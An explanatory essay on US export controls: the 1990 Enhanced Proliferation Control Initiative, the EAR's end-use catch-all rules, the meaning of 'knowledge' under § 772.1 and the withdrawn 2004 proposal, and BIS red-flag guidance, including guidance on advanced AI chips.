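# The Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative and the knowledge standards of US export control

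## How controls on end use began, 1990–91

President George H. W. Bush's administration announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI), a United States export control policy, on December 13, 1990. It extended export licensing to ordinary goods. Under the rules that followed, a company needs a license to export any product, even a water pump, if it knows the product will be used in work on missiles or chemical or biological weapons, or if the government has told it that a license is necessary. A similar rule for nuclear weapons was already in force.

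These rules are now in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR. BIS was called the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) until 2002.

### Lists, and the goods outside them

An export license is official permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Governments mostly use lists to decide which exports need one. The US Commerce Control List describes items by technical properties, such as how accurately a machine tool cuts or what alloy lines a valve. Each entry also gives the reasons for control, such as missile technology or nuclear nonproliferation. An exporter finds the entry that fits its product, looks up the destination in a chart of countries, and applies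 for a license if the chart marks that reason for that country. Under this list-based control, the license requirement depends on what the item is and where it is going.

A product that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry on the list is classified as EAR99. Most US exports are EAR99, and companies can usually ship them without a license unless the destination is under embargo.

The weakness of a control list is that weapons programs also need ordinary goods. A nerve agent plant needs plumbing, wiring and air conditioning, and a missile factory needs trucks and lathes. If the government listed all such goods, it would be licensing most of the country's industrial trade, so the people who draft the list set technical thresholds and leave goods below them uncontrolled. A buyer can then choose a less precise machine that falls just below the threshold and make up the difference with time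 and labor.

An end-use control bases the license requirement on what someone will do with the item, while an end-user control bases it on who will receive or use the item. The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutes to which BIS restricts exports. Either kind is a catch-all control if it applies to items whether or not they are on the Commerce Control List. EPCI's rules on exports are catch-all controls based on end use.

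### The nuclear rule and the Iraqi example

The United States already had one such control. After Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, the Commerce Department's regulations required a license for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knew or had "reason to know" that the buyer would use it, directly or indirectly, in nuclear explosives or in certain sensitive nuclear plants. These included plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

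Nothing comparable covered missiles or chemical and biological weapons. For these, the United States and its partners relied on lists, which they coordinated through two informal groups. The Australia Group coordinates export controls on materials and technology for chemical and biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987, aims to limit the spread of missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Control Regimes* notes that the missile regime rests on an informal agreement, not a treaty. Each member government writes and applies its own export rules.

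During the 1980s, Iraq built chemical weapons plants and a missile industry partly with Western civilian equipment that these lists did not cover, much of it ordinary. In July 1990, the month before Iraq invaded Kuwait, the White House stopped a shipment of industrial furnaces that Consarc, a New Jersey manufacturer, had sold to Iraq. The Iraqi buyer had said the furnaces would be used to make artificial limbs for wounded veterans, but they could also melt metals for nuclear weapons.

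The nuclear catch-all was in force throughout the Consarc sale, but it applied only to a seller who knew, or should have known, of a nuclear use, and this buyer had stated a harmless one. The case therefore supports giving officials the power to intervene based on their own information, as well as extending the seller's duty to other weapons, and the 1991 rules did both. Those EPCI rules were already in draft by the time United Nations inspectors uncovered the full extent of Iraq's nuclear program after the Gulf War.

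### From policy to regulation

Officials had an interagency paper ready by September 25, 1990, that grouped the proposed measures into four packages. On November 16 President Bush signed Executive Order 12735, which declared the spread of chemical and biological weapons a national emergency and directed the Departments of State and Commerce to control exports that would help a country acquire them. The order also gave the government a legal basis to act after the Export Administration Act, the usual statutory basis for the EAR, lapsed at the end of September. Bush refused in November to sign the bill that would have renewed and amended the Act.

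Besides announcing tighter controls, the White House (1990) statement of December 13 promised exporters faster licensing, under procedures due by January 1, 1991, and a "presumption of approval" for their applications. The Cold War was ending, and the United States and its allies had agreed that June to shorten their common list of goods controlled for export to the Soviet bloc. A shorter list gives a government that still worries about Iraq or Libya more reason to want a rule about how goods will be used.

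In the same statement, Bush settled long-pending applications to export high-performance computers to Brazil, India and China. He approved several, on condition of "stringent safeguards" to keep the machines in peaceful civilian use. The computers already needed licenses because they were on the list, so the government could attach conditions to each sale. EPCI was for sales that would not otherwise have required a license application.

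The White House described the initiative itself in three parts:

- worldwide export controls on 50 chemicals that can serve as ingredients of chemical weapons;
- licenses for exports that might be related to missiles or to chemical and biological weapons, on the model of the existing nuclear requirement;
- civil and criminal penalties for US citizens who knowingly take part in activities that spread missile technology or chemical weapons.

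The first part was an ordinary list-based control with a longer list. The second and third parts introduced a new approach and took longer to write.

The administration's target for the whole package was February 16, 1991, but the chemical controls were about a month late. The General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, found that the United States extended licensing in March to all 50 ingredient chemicals identified by the Australia Group, and also controlled related manufacturing equipment and technology. According to the GAO (1991), every member of the group agreed in May to control the same 50 chemicals worldwide by the end of the year.

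BXA published the end-use rule on March 13 only as a proposal for public comment. On August 15, 1991, it published an interim rule (56 FR 40494), which takes effect while the agency still accepts comments.

### The design of the 1991 rules

At that time most goods left the country under a "general license", a standing permission that exporters could use without applying. Other goods needed an "individual validated license", which the government granted to a named exporter for a specific transaction. EPCI required an individual license for a sale that would otherwise have gone under a general license if the exporter knew that the item was for a missile, chemical weapon or biological weapon program in a place the rules covered, or if BXA informed the exporter that the sale needed a license. The second condition applied whatever the exporter knew. Companies argued hard over the meaning of "know"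 in the first.

The rules applied only to certain destinations. BXA published a list of destinations of concern for chemical and biological weapons in 1991, but the missile list did not follow until June 16, 1992. Holmes (1992) reproduced the missile list in *U.S. Tightens Controls on Missile Components*, a report for the US Information Agency. For seven of its 21 countries (Brazil, China, India, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa), the list gave particular projects, among them India's Agni and Prithvi missiles, Pakistan's Hatf series and North Korea's No Dong 1. Several of the entries were space launchers, which share much of their technology with long-range missiles. The other 14 countries, from Bahrain to Yemen, appeared together under "Middle East", with no projects named. The controls also covered re-exports, which are shipments of American goods from one foreign country to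 another.

Iran Watch's *Missiles too Dangerous to Name* criticized the list for omitting missile projects, especially those in the Middle East. It reported that a 1991 draft had named 38 projects, but the published version named 21, with all the Middle Eastern projects removed. It blamed the removals on pressure from Israel and other countries that were building missiles. It argued that American companies could not legally sell "even a pencil sharpener" to a project they knew was missile-related, but that they could know this only from the Commerce Department's list.

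That critique goes too far, because a company can learn what a customer does from the customer's letters or from its own engineers when they visit the site. The list also covered the Middle East as a whole, so leaving out the names did not exempt the region. But the critique has a point about information. Exporters have no intelligence service. If the government knows that an institute designs missiles and does not publish the fact, an honest seller may ship to it for years without breaking the rule.

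The third element restricted what people could do, because someone can help a weapons program without exporting anything from the United States, for instance by arranging a loan or working in a foreign laboratory. The 1991 rules barred "US persons", a term that includes companies as well as individuals, from knowingly assisting the covered missile, chemical and biological programs unless they had a license. Holmes listed finance, insurance, shipping and brokering among the forbidden kinds of help for missile work.

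### The complaint about going alone

Exporters' main economic objection was that the United States was acting alone. If an American firm has to turn down an order for pumps and a German or Japanese firm can fill it, the weapons plant gets its pumps and the American firm loses a customer. The objection is strongest for the goods that EPCI added, because they are ordinary goods with many makers.

The government answered that it would go first and bring others along. According to the GAO, the National Security Council had said in December 1990 that the United States should take a leading role in expanding controls on the chemicals. This approach worked within months for the 50 chemicals but took years for catch-all controls. The European Community adopted a common catch-all control in 1994, which took effect in 1995. It put a slightly different duty on exporters. They needed authorization if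 the authorities had informed them of a weapons use, but if they found out themselves, they had to notify the authorities, who then decided whether to require a license. Japan introduced a broad catch-all control in 2002. The Australia Group added one to its guidelines that year, and the Missile Technology Control Regime did so in 2003. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required all states to maintain export controls against the spread of these weapons, including controls on end users.

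The exporters were right about the early 1990s, but their argument has weakened since, although other countries do not necessarily enforce the rules they have adopted. A separate complaint concerned cost. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment observed in a 1994 report that the costs of export controls fall mainly on companies that make controlled goods. A catch-all control extends part of that burden to makers of unlisted goods, because they also have to consider who their customers are.

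### The rules in their present form

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulation; Simplification of Export Administration Regulations* (1995) proposed completely reorganizing the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), with the list-based license rules in one part and the rules on end uses and end users in another. The final version appeared in March 1996, and the arrangement has lasted. Part 742 deals with the list and expressly excludes the end-use controls on unlisted items, which are in Part 744. The opening section of Part 744, in the EAR's *Control Policy* (2001), introduces bans on exports for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons uses, and for nuclear propulsion at sea.

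The three weapons sections apply to every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. They differ in the places they cover.

| Section | Uses that trigger a license requirement | Where |
|---|---|---|
| § 744.2 | Nuclear explosives; nuclear work outside international inspection; enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production and plutonium fuel fabrication, even under inspection | Everywhere except a short list of close partners |
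| § 744.3 | Rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers | Countries in the EAR's Country Group D:4, which include China, Pakistan and much of the Middle East |
| § 744.3 | Rockets and drones of any range for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Worldwide, except the nuclear forces of the NATO members that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers |
| § 744.4 | Design, development, production, stockpiling or use of chemical or biological weapons | Worldwide |

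Section 744.3 also requires a license when an exporter knows that its product will go into a rocket or drone in a Group D:4 country but cannot find out the range or intended payload. Under each of the three sections, BIS can impose the license requirement by informing an exporter. The chemical and biological control, which applied to a list of destinations in 1991, is now global.

Section 744.6 descends from the 1991 limits on US persons. It covers US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. They need a license to "support" nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons in the places the section covers. Support includes shipping foreign-made goods not otherwise subject to the EAR and doing any work that the person knows may assist a weapons program. An American engineer who repairs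 a French compressor at a foreign nerve agent plant needs a license, even though no American product is involved.

### One pump, several buyers

Suppose a company in Ohio makes a small cast-iron pump for moving water. The Commerce Control List covers some pumps, including seal-less models made of corrosion-resistant materials and suited to toxic chemicals. The water pump matches no entry, so it is classified as EAR99.

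A bottling plant in Egypt orders ten units. Egypt is not under a general embargo, the plant is not on any of the government's lists of restricted parties, and the seller does not know of any weapons use, so the seller can ship without a license.

Now the order comes from a factory that the seller knows is producing nerve agent. The pumps will only circulate cooling water, but that still counts as use in producing a chemical weapon, so § 744.4 requires a license regardless of the country. BIS would judge the application by whether the export would make a material contribution to the weapons program, and would probably refuse it.

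If the buyer instead builds missiles with a range of 400 kilometers, the license requirement depends on the country. Egypt is in Group D:4, so the sale needs a license. Brazil was on the 1992 missile list but is not in Group D:4, so § 744.3 would require a license for a sale to a Brazilian factory only if the missiles were meant to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Finally, the bottling plant may be a front that passes the pumps on to the nerve agent factory. A seller who does not suspect this, and has had no notice from BIS, does not violate § 744.4 by shipping them. The answer is less clear if the bottling plant ordered far more pumps than it could use and refused to say where it would install them.

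## What counts as "knowledge"

The Ohio pump maker is not certain that the bottling plant is a front. Whether the company needs a license depends on how certain it must be to have "knowledge." Section 772.1 of the EAR, the regulations' glossary, defines the term in two sentences.

### The text of § 772.1

The definition begins with "positive knowledge" that a circumstance exists. The seller has this if it has seen the buyer's contract to supply the nerve agent factory. Positive knowledge also covers something "substantially certain to occur". This extension is necessary because end-use rules concern the future, and nobody has installed the pumps yet on the day they are shipped.

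The definition also includes "awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will occur, though the regulations don't specify a percentage. A seller who thinks the plant is very likely a front has this awareness, even if an innocent explanation remains possible.

Nobody can observe awareness directly, so the definition names two kinds of evidence for it. One is conscious disregard of known facts, as when the export manager notices that the order is ten times what the plant could use and ships it anyway. The other is willful avoidance of facts, as when the manager tells the sales staff to stop asking where the pumps will go. Under the definition, awareness "is inferred" from such evidence, not merely allowed to be inferred. On a strict reading, a seller who avoided the facts therefore counts as aware whatever those facts would have shown. A more natural reading treats avoidance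 as evidence to weigh with the rest, since people seldom avoid facts they expect to be favorable.

Under § 772.1, a person can have "knowledge" of something that turns out to be false, which is impossible in the ordinary sense of the word. A seller who is aware of a high probability that its pumps will serve a nerve agent factory needs a license, and breaks the rule by shipping without one, even if the buyer ends up using the pumps to bottle water.

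### "Reason to know"

The definition treats "know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of one term. Lawyers ordinarily use "reason to know" more broadly than "know". People have reason to know a fact when the information in front of them would lead someone of ordinary intelligence to infer it, whether or not they did so themselves. In this sense, a careless seller who never put the clues together has reason to know. Treating the phrases as synonyms narrows "reason to know" to exclude that seller, who was not aware of a high probability that the fact was true.

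The narrowing is open to challenge because the definition states what knowledge "includes", and an enforcement lawyer could argue that the list is not exhaustive. Readers may also still take the older phrase, "reason to know", in its ordinary sense. In 2004 William Root, an export control consultant, asked BIS to delete "or reason to know" from draft guidance because, coming after "knowledge", it suggested something broader.

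Carlson and Huneke's *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)* ranks the phrases the other way round, treating the EAR's "high probability" as more "elastic" than the "reason to know" or "should have known" often used in US sanctions law. This looks backwards as a description of states of mind, since "should have known" covers people who suspected nothing. It makes more sense as a forecast about enforcement, because officials can build a case for "high probability" from circumstantial evidence, and Carlson and Huneke expect them to do so more often.

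### Where the wording came from

In 1988, Congress wrote nearly the same words into the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bars companies from bribing foreign officials. The Act had previously covered a company that paid an agent while having "reason to know" that the agent would pass on a bribe. Congress dropped that phrase, and the conference report explained that mere negligence would not count as knowledge. Like the pump maker, a company that pays an agent hands something to an intermediary and does not see what happens next.

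The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) included a definition of knowledge in its March 1991 proposal for the EPCI rules. Companies objected to it, and BXA left it out of the August interim rule. The definition entered the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in March 1996, as part of a general rewrite that BXA had proposed the year before. Some later accounts date the definition to 1991 and others to 1996, perhaps because BXA proposed it five years before adopting it.

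BXA thus borrowed a definition that Congress had written to get rid of "reason to know", and then listed "reason to know" as another term for knowledge. That history favors the narrow reading. Section 772.1 also omits the bribery statute's exception, under which awareness of a high probability does not amount to knowledge if the person "actually believes" that the circumstance does not exist. A naive exporter therefore has no express defense, though the practical difference may be small, because someone who sincerely believes that a buyer is honest is hardly aware of a high probability that the buyer is lying.

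### The 2004 proposal

In October 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to change the definition. Its *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) would have replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not". It would also have added a "reasonable person" test, under which a party would know a fact if a reasonable person in its situation, considering the circumstances, would conclude that the fact was more likely than not. Finally, it would have removed the words "known to a person" from the phrase about disregarding facts and made clear that officials could infer awareness from other kinds of evidence too.

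BIS maintained that the new threshold was "not a change from current policy and practice". It argued that careful companies already refused a sale or applied for a license when they thought a weapons use was more likely than not. That may well have been true, but the law had not required them to do so.

Most of the 18 letters in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Record of Comments* rejected the claim. David Kirby, of the firm CustomsPoint, wrote that ordinary readers would take "more likely than not" to mean 51% or more, and "high probability" to mean perhaps 80% to 100%. The Customs and International Trade Bar Association and the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy pointed out that courts link "more likely than not" to the preponderance of the evidence, the usual test in civil suits, and "high probability" to the stricter "clear and convincing" test. Boeing predicted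 that if the legal threshold were lowered, companies that keep a safety margin would set their own thresholds even lower.

The argument from standards of proof shows how lawyers understand the words, but it confuses how sure a judge must be about the exporter, which a standard of proof governs, with how sure the exporter was about the buyer. The definition concerns the latter. In a civil case, a judge can find it barely more likely than not that the exporter was aware of a 90% chance of diversion.

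Three pump sellers show what was at stake. In the table, a weapons use means one that would require a license.

| Seller's own estimate of a weapons use | A reasonable person's estimate on the same facts | Current definition | 2004 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Knows | Knows |
| 55% | 55% | Probably does not know | Knows |
| 10% | 60% | Does not know, unless the seller avoided or disregarded facts | Knows |

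The seller at 55% is in a weaker position than the table suggests. That estimate came from warning signs, and BIS expects a seller who sees such signs to ask about them. If the seller stops asking because the next answer might raise the figure to 90%, that is willful avoidance. The seller at 10% has only misjudged the customer. The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, a group of trade associations, objected that the reasonable-person test would treat this kind of negligence as knowledge, which Congress had ruled out in the bribery law.

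BIS offered a "safe harbor" in exchange. An exporter could report its warning signs and how it had resolved them, wait about 45 days for an answer, and gain protection if BIS agreed. The safe harbor did not protect anyone who actually thought a weapons use was more likely than not. The coalition compared this to a bank that lends only to people who can prove they do not need the money. Several commenters expected exporters to apply for a license instead.

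At a meeting in March 2005, Catherine Thornberry, an export consultant on an advisory committee to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), asked what the proposed rule was meant to achieve. A Commerce Department lawyer answered that it was meant to clarify. BIS never identified a case it had lost, or a shipment it had failed to stop, because of the existing wording. It withdrew the proposal on October 18, 2006, in a notice with the same title, citing the public comments and its own review of the existing regulations, and left the 1996 definition in place.

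### Needing a license, owing a penalty, committing a crime

Whether an ordinary water pump needs an export license depends partly on what the seller knows. If the bottling plant deceives an honest seller who has had no notice from BIS, the seller does not need a license. The government therefore cannot fine the seller for exporting without one, even if an investigator later finds the pumps in a nerve agent factory.

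Suppose the company ships Egypt one of the corrosion-resistant chemical pumps on the Commerce Control List, which needs a license because of what it is and where it is going. If a clerk misreads the list and sends the pump without a license, the company has violated the EAR, however innocent the mistake. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties for export violations without proving knowledge, a rule known as strict liability. But some license requirements apply only if the exporter has knowledge, and strict liability does not make them apply without it.

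In its comments on the 2004 proposal, the American Bar Association's international law section warned that the new definition would leave "little, if any, practical difference" between knowledge and strict liability. That was an overstatement, because a reasonable-person test would still have protected a seller deceived by a fraud good enough to fool a reasonable person. The section's concern about hindsight was more justified, because every oddity in an order looks like a clue once the goods have turned up in a weapons plant.

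A criminal conviction requires more than knowledge as § 772.1 defines it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 punishes people who "willfully" violate the rules with up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Willfulness generally means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, and prosecutors must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. A seller who is aware of a high probability of a weapons use but has never heard of Part 744 still needs a license, but may not be committing a crime by exporting without one.

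Section 764.2(e) creates a civil charge, "acting with knowledge of a violation", that falls between the strict civil penalty and the crime. It applies when a person sells, transfers, finances, services or otherwise deals with an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS can add this charge when the goods needed a license regardless of what the person knew. Many disputes about what a company knew arise under this provision, even though the goods are on the control list.

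### What a company knows

*Looking through a Glass Onion* (Carlson and Huneke, 2025) praises the definition's "simplicity and clarity". The definition is fairly clear for one person deciding about one sale, but most exporters are companies, and § 772.1 does not explain when a company knows something.

BIS's charges against Amplifier Research, a Pennsylvania manufacturer, included that the company itself had acted with knowledge, because of one manager's conduct. According to Export Law Blog, Timothy Gormley, who ran the company's export controls, disguised the proper classification of products, put invented license numbers on shipping documents, let goods ship before BIS had ruled on the license applications, and told colleagues that licenses existed when they did not. A judge sentenced Gormley to 42 months in prison. BIS settled with the company for a suspended $500,000 fine and a full audit.

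The blog objected that Gormley knew but that nothing showed senior management did. A reader replied that management had never audited the export program, and that this might amount to willful avoidance. The blog answered that failing to audit is avoidance only if there were warning signs to ignore. The text of § 772.1 supports the blog's position, because failing to look for facts is different from deliberately avoiding them.

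BIS did not need the avoidance theory, however. In its guidance, BIS warns exporters that it can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, and agency law does the same for employees acting within their jobs. The exception for an employee who acts purely against the employer, such as an embezzler, does not fit Gormley, whose deception of the company got its products sold. The result is harsh on the managers Gormley lied to, but a company that was not responsible for what its export manager knew would have reason to hire someone pliable.

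Knowledge was easier to establish in the Cadence case. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that Cadence Design Systems, a California maker of chip-design tools, had agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. The company and its Chinese subsidiary had supplied a customer called Central South CAD Center, an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015. Employees in China knew that the customer was the university, and the head of sales there told colleagues to write its real name only in Chinese characters. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. The Entity List required a license for these sales regardless of what the employees knew, but their knowledge was relevant to the criminal charge.

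What a company knows is harder to determine when no single employee knows enough. Suppose a saleswoman at the pump company knows that the order is far too large, and a colleague in marketing has read that the plant's owner also runs a pesticide factory under investigation. Neither has heard what the other knows. Together the facts might suggest a high probability of weapons use, but nobody in the company has drawn that conclusion.

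In its comments on the 2004 proposal, Sun Microsystems called knowledge an "anthropomorphic concept" when applied to a multinational. It described customer data scattered among thousands of employees in 90 or more countries, much of it collected for marketing and unconnected to any sale. Some American courts have let juries combine what different employees knew. This is easier to justify for facts than for awareness of a high probability, which is a conclusion that someone has to reach. The case against a company is stronger if it arranged for the information to be divided, for example by forbidding the sales staff to talk to the export office. Without such evidence, the text of § 772.1 favors the company.

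### An unread warning

Unisol International sold thermal imaging cameras to buyers in Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela without the required licenses. Another company that had bought similar cameras from Unisol had already written to tell Unisol that the cameras required a license, after US officials intercepted that company's own shipment to Ecuador. BIS charged Unisol with five knowing violations, and Unisol settled for $250,000, of which BIS would waive $100,000 if there were no further violations.

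In *Yet Another U.S. Exporter Penalized for Unlicensed Exports*, Thompson, a trade lawyer, notes that the charging letter does not address whether anyone at Unisol read the warning. Thompson thinks that receiving it arguably made its contents facts known to Unisol, and that ignoring it would be willful avoidance. An employee who saw the subject line and decided not to open the message avoided a fact, but if the message went to a former employee's mailbox, nobody disregarded or avoided anything. Because Unisol settled, no court had to decide between these possibilities.

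Thompson would go further and hold exporters to facts "reasonably available to them", such as control classifications on a manufacturer's website. That is sensible advice for a compliance department, but as a reading of the definition it comes close to the reasonable-person test that BIS proposed in 2004 and later abandoned.

### Facts learned after shipment

Under the weapons end-use rules, whether an export needs a license depends on what the exporter knows at the time of export. If the pump maker ships ten units in March and learns in May that they are cooling nerve agent, the March shipment does not become a violation. From May onward, however, the company needs a license to send spare parts, because it now knows what the parts are for.

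Repairing the original pumps is more complicated. The seller broke no rule in March, but the bottling plant probably did when it transferred American goods to a factory whose work it knew about, because the EAR also cover transfers within a foreign country. If so, § 764.2(e) and the parallel General Prohibition Ten bar the seller from servicing those pumps with knowledge of that violation.

Boeing raised a serious version of this problem in its comments on the 2004 proposal. A company that comes to suspect a past violation involving an airliner may have to stop maintaining it while it is still carrying passengers. Boeing argued that even "high probability" was too low a threshold for matters of flight safety. The objection has force because refusing to service an airplane already in use may cause harm, whereas refusing to sell a pump prevents it.

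### The incentive not to know

If knowledge creates the duty, a seller can avoid it by not knowing. Henry Sokolski, who had worked on missile proliferation at the Pentagon, made a related complaint soon after the first EPCI rules. In *Proliferation* (1994), he urged Congress not to rely on license requirements that apply only if an exporter is "foolish enough to admit" that goods are going directly to a forbidden place. Smugglers send goods through respectable countries, and a dishonest exporter will not volunteer the real destination.

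BIS's own count gives the complaint some support. In 2003, only 149 businesses applied for the kind of license required because of what an exporter knows about the end use or end user. The number is hard to interpret because a company that discovers a weapons buyer will usually drop the sale instead of applying. Still, few exporters seem to use license applications to tell the government what they suspect.

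The usual reply is that the definition already covers willful avoidance, so officials don't need an exporter to admit that it knew. Bribery cases such as *United States v. Kozeny* (2011) show how this works. In *Kozeny*, an appeals court upheld the conviction of an investor in the privatization of a former Soviet state's oil company. As Carlson and Huneke summarize the evidence, the investor was aware of pervasive corruption in the country and of reports that a business partner had acted corruptly before, and had placed shell companies between himself and the partner. A jury could infer from facts like these that the investor was aware of a high probability of bribery. Carlson and Huneke suggest that exporters ask themselves what they think is really happening, for instance when a customer is added to the Entity List and a newly formed subsidiary starts placing its orders.

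This means the rule can also bind people who don't admit what they knew. It is less effective against ignorance, because willful avoidance requires some suspicion that there is something to avoid. A seller who takes orders through a website, checks the names against the government's lists and never thinks about the customers again has not willfully avoided knowledge.

A competitor of that seller might order a credit report on every new buyer and learn that nobody can identify the plant's owner. The competitor would then have to explain that fact and might lose the sale, while the seller that didn't investigate could lawfully ship. The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer described the same incentive from the exporters' side in its comments on the 2004 proposal. It wrote that companies selling goods as harmless as shoelaces and nails had to set up compliance programs for fear that an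 employee "might have heard some stray fact".

The reasonable-person test would have narrowed this gap, but it would have left every seller of nails unsure how much a reasonable seller would find out. Sokolski's remedy was to require licenses for sensitive items whatever the destination. That works for high-performance furnaces but not for water pumps. For ordinary goods, a less burdensome remedy is for the government to tell sellers what it knows. BIS did this in 2025 by issuing guidance on some Chinese-designed chips. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says the guidance "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry", so a seller who has read it can no longer claim not to know what it contains.

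## Red flags and "is informed" notices

The 2025 guidance on Chinese-designed chips named particular products, but a company that sells water pumps gets nothing so specific and has to judge a customer mostly from the order itself. In December 1993 the Commerce Department published a method for doing this under the heading "Know Your Customer", which is now Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the EAR. BIS can also require a license by informing the seller that the sale needs one, even if the seller has noticed nothing wrong.

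### What BIS expects a seller to do

Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a seller first looks for "red flags", circumstances suggesting that an export may be going to an improper use, user or destination. Examples include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a buyer offering cash for a machine that companies normally finance, and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. The supplement's list is illustrative, so the seller also has to consider oddities not on it.

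If the information an exporter receives contains no red flags, the exporter may rely on what the customer says and repeat it in export documents. BIS states that there is then "no affirmative duty upon exporters to inquire, verify" or otherwise investigate the customer's account, unless the EAR expressly requires it. The exporter must still classify its product and check the government's lists of restricted parties.

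A red flag creates a duty to ask about the end use, the end user or the final destination. The seller must not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach it. BIS gives the example of a company that has its sales force tell customers not to discuss what the product is for. Such a policy would not protect the company, and BIS would usually treat it as a reason for a heavier penalty.

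Employees also need a way to report doubts to a senior person who can evaluate them. BIS warns that it could treat a lack of such procedures as a form of self-blinding. This position goes further than § 772.1, which refers to willful avoidance.

After the inquiry, the seller reconsiders everything it has learned and can ship if the answers explain the red flags. Otherwise, BIS advises it to drop the sale or submit the facts, normally as a license application, and wait.

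### The bottling plant's second order

Suppose the Egyptian bottling plant, which bought ten pumps last year, now orders 100. It declines the installation included in the price and asks the Ohio company to deliver the pumps to a freight forwarder in Alexandria. Each of these facts is a red flag, so the company has to ask where the pumps will go and who will install them.

The plant might answer that its parent company is refitting nine other plants, that the parent's own engineers will do the work, and that the forwarder will distribute the pumps. This would explain all three red flags, but it comes from the party under suspicion. A sensible seller would ask for the nine addresses and confirm the project with the parent, using a telephone number it found independently. The seller can ship if these checks confirm the plant's explanation.

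Now suppose the plant gives a single address, which turns out to be a pesticide factory whose owner will not describe its products. Pesticide factories need cooling water too, so the seller may think a weapons use possible but unlikely. On that estimate the seller does not have "knowledge" under § 772.1, but BIS still advises it not to ship because the red flags are unresolved. This advice asks for more caution than the definition requires, and the supplement describes the consequence of shipping anyway only as a "risk" of having had knowledge.

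If the company applies for a license, other agencies join the review. Brian Nilsson, a Commerce Department export policy analyst, described the process in a speech, *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000). Commerce refers applications most often to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and intelligence agencies take part in many cases. The reviewing agencies consider, among other things, whether the item suits its stated use and how much it could contribute to a weapon, so the company gets an answer based on information it could not have obtained itself.

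### Advice that does not interpret the law

BIS says its guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR", so ignoring it is not in itself a violation, but BIS can use the guidance as evidence. An exporter who accepted cash for an expensive machine will find it hard to argue that the payment seemed normal when the government's published list calls it a warning sign.

Enforcement officials have been paying more attention to such evidence. *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion* (Carlson and Huneke, 2025) cites two BIS guidance documents and an enforcement action from July to October 2024 that relied on the "high probability" part of the definition. It also cites a December 2024 report by a Senate subcommittee's majority staff, which recommended that BIS charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate red flags sufficiently and violations occur. Taken literally, the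 recommendation would treat an inadequate investigation as knowledge, which the definition alone does not do.

The disclaimer fits the older red flags better than the newer ones. The first 12 are general signs of a suspicious sale. The list has since grown to 29, and most of the additions concern semiconductors and computing. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs counted eight of them in a December 2024 rule. Some of these work well because they depend on facts the seller already has. One applies when a new customer asks for a product that the seller designed for a company now on the Entity List.

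Other red flags are hard to distinguish from law. Red flag 27 concerns a factory joined by a bridge or tunnel to a building that makes advanced chips. BIS treats the two buildings as one facility unless it has issued an advisory opinion that resolves the question. An exporter therefore cannot resolve this red flag through its own inquiries, which is the usual method.

Red flag 28, from January 2025, warned cloud companies about training AI models for certain foreign customers. It relied on 4E091, a control list entry for the numerical "weights" that a model learns in training. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed that entry in November 2026, so the warning now refers to a control that no longer exists.

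### Red flags for advanced chips

BIS published a separate list of 11 red flags on May 13, 2025, in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025). The list covers high-performance chips and the servers that contain them. Several concern the buyer's identity, for example when a company has almost no online presence or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.

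Another red flag applies when the seller cannot determine where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. This matters because a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia, for example, is subject to the same restriction as one in China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a license to send advanced computing items to any company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, wherever the company is located. Country Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

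The first two red flags on the 2025 list are much less useful. One applies to customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the United States first restricted them. The other applies to customers that did receive some, but whose purchases have risen significantly since. Between them they cover most of the companies that have built AI data centers during the boom, honest or not. A better test is whether the data center can confirm that it has enough electricity, cooling and floor space to run the servers. If it cannot, the servers are probably going somewhere else.

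BIS also listed steps that companies "should take" to vet new customers even without a red flag. These include checking when the customer was incorporated and who owns it, and getting a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what. BIS suggests that suppliers visit the data center or hire an auditor, and that they look more closely at sites that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing these chips.

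These checks go well beyond the general rule that a seller who sees no red flags need not investigate. Corr (2003) had already complained in *The Wall Still Stands!* that officials were shifting checks on end users and end uses onto private business. The shift is reasonable for chips, since a site visit costs little compared with a shipment of AI servers, but it would make no sense for an order of ten water pumps.

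### The ownership red flag

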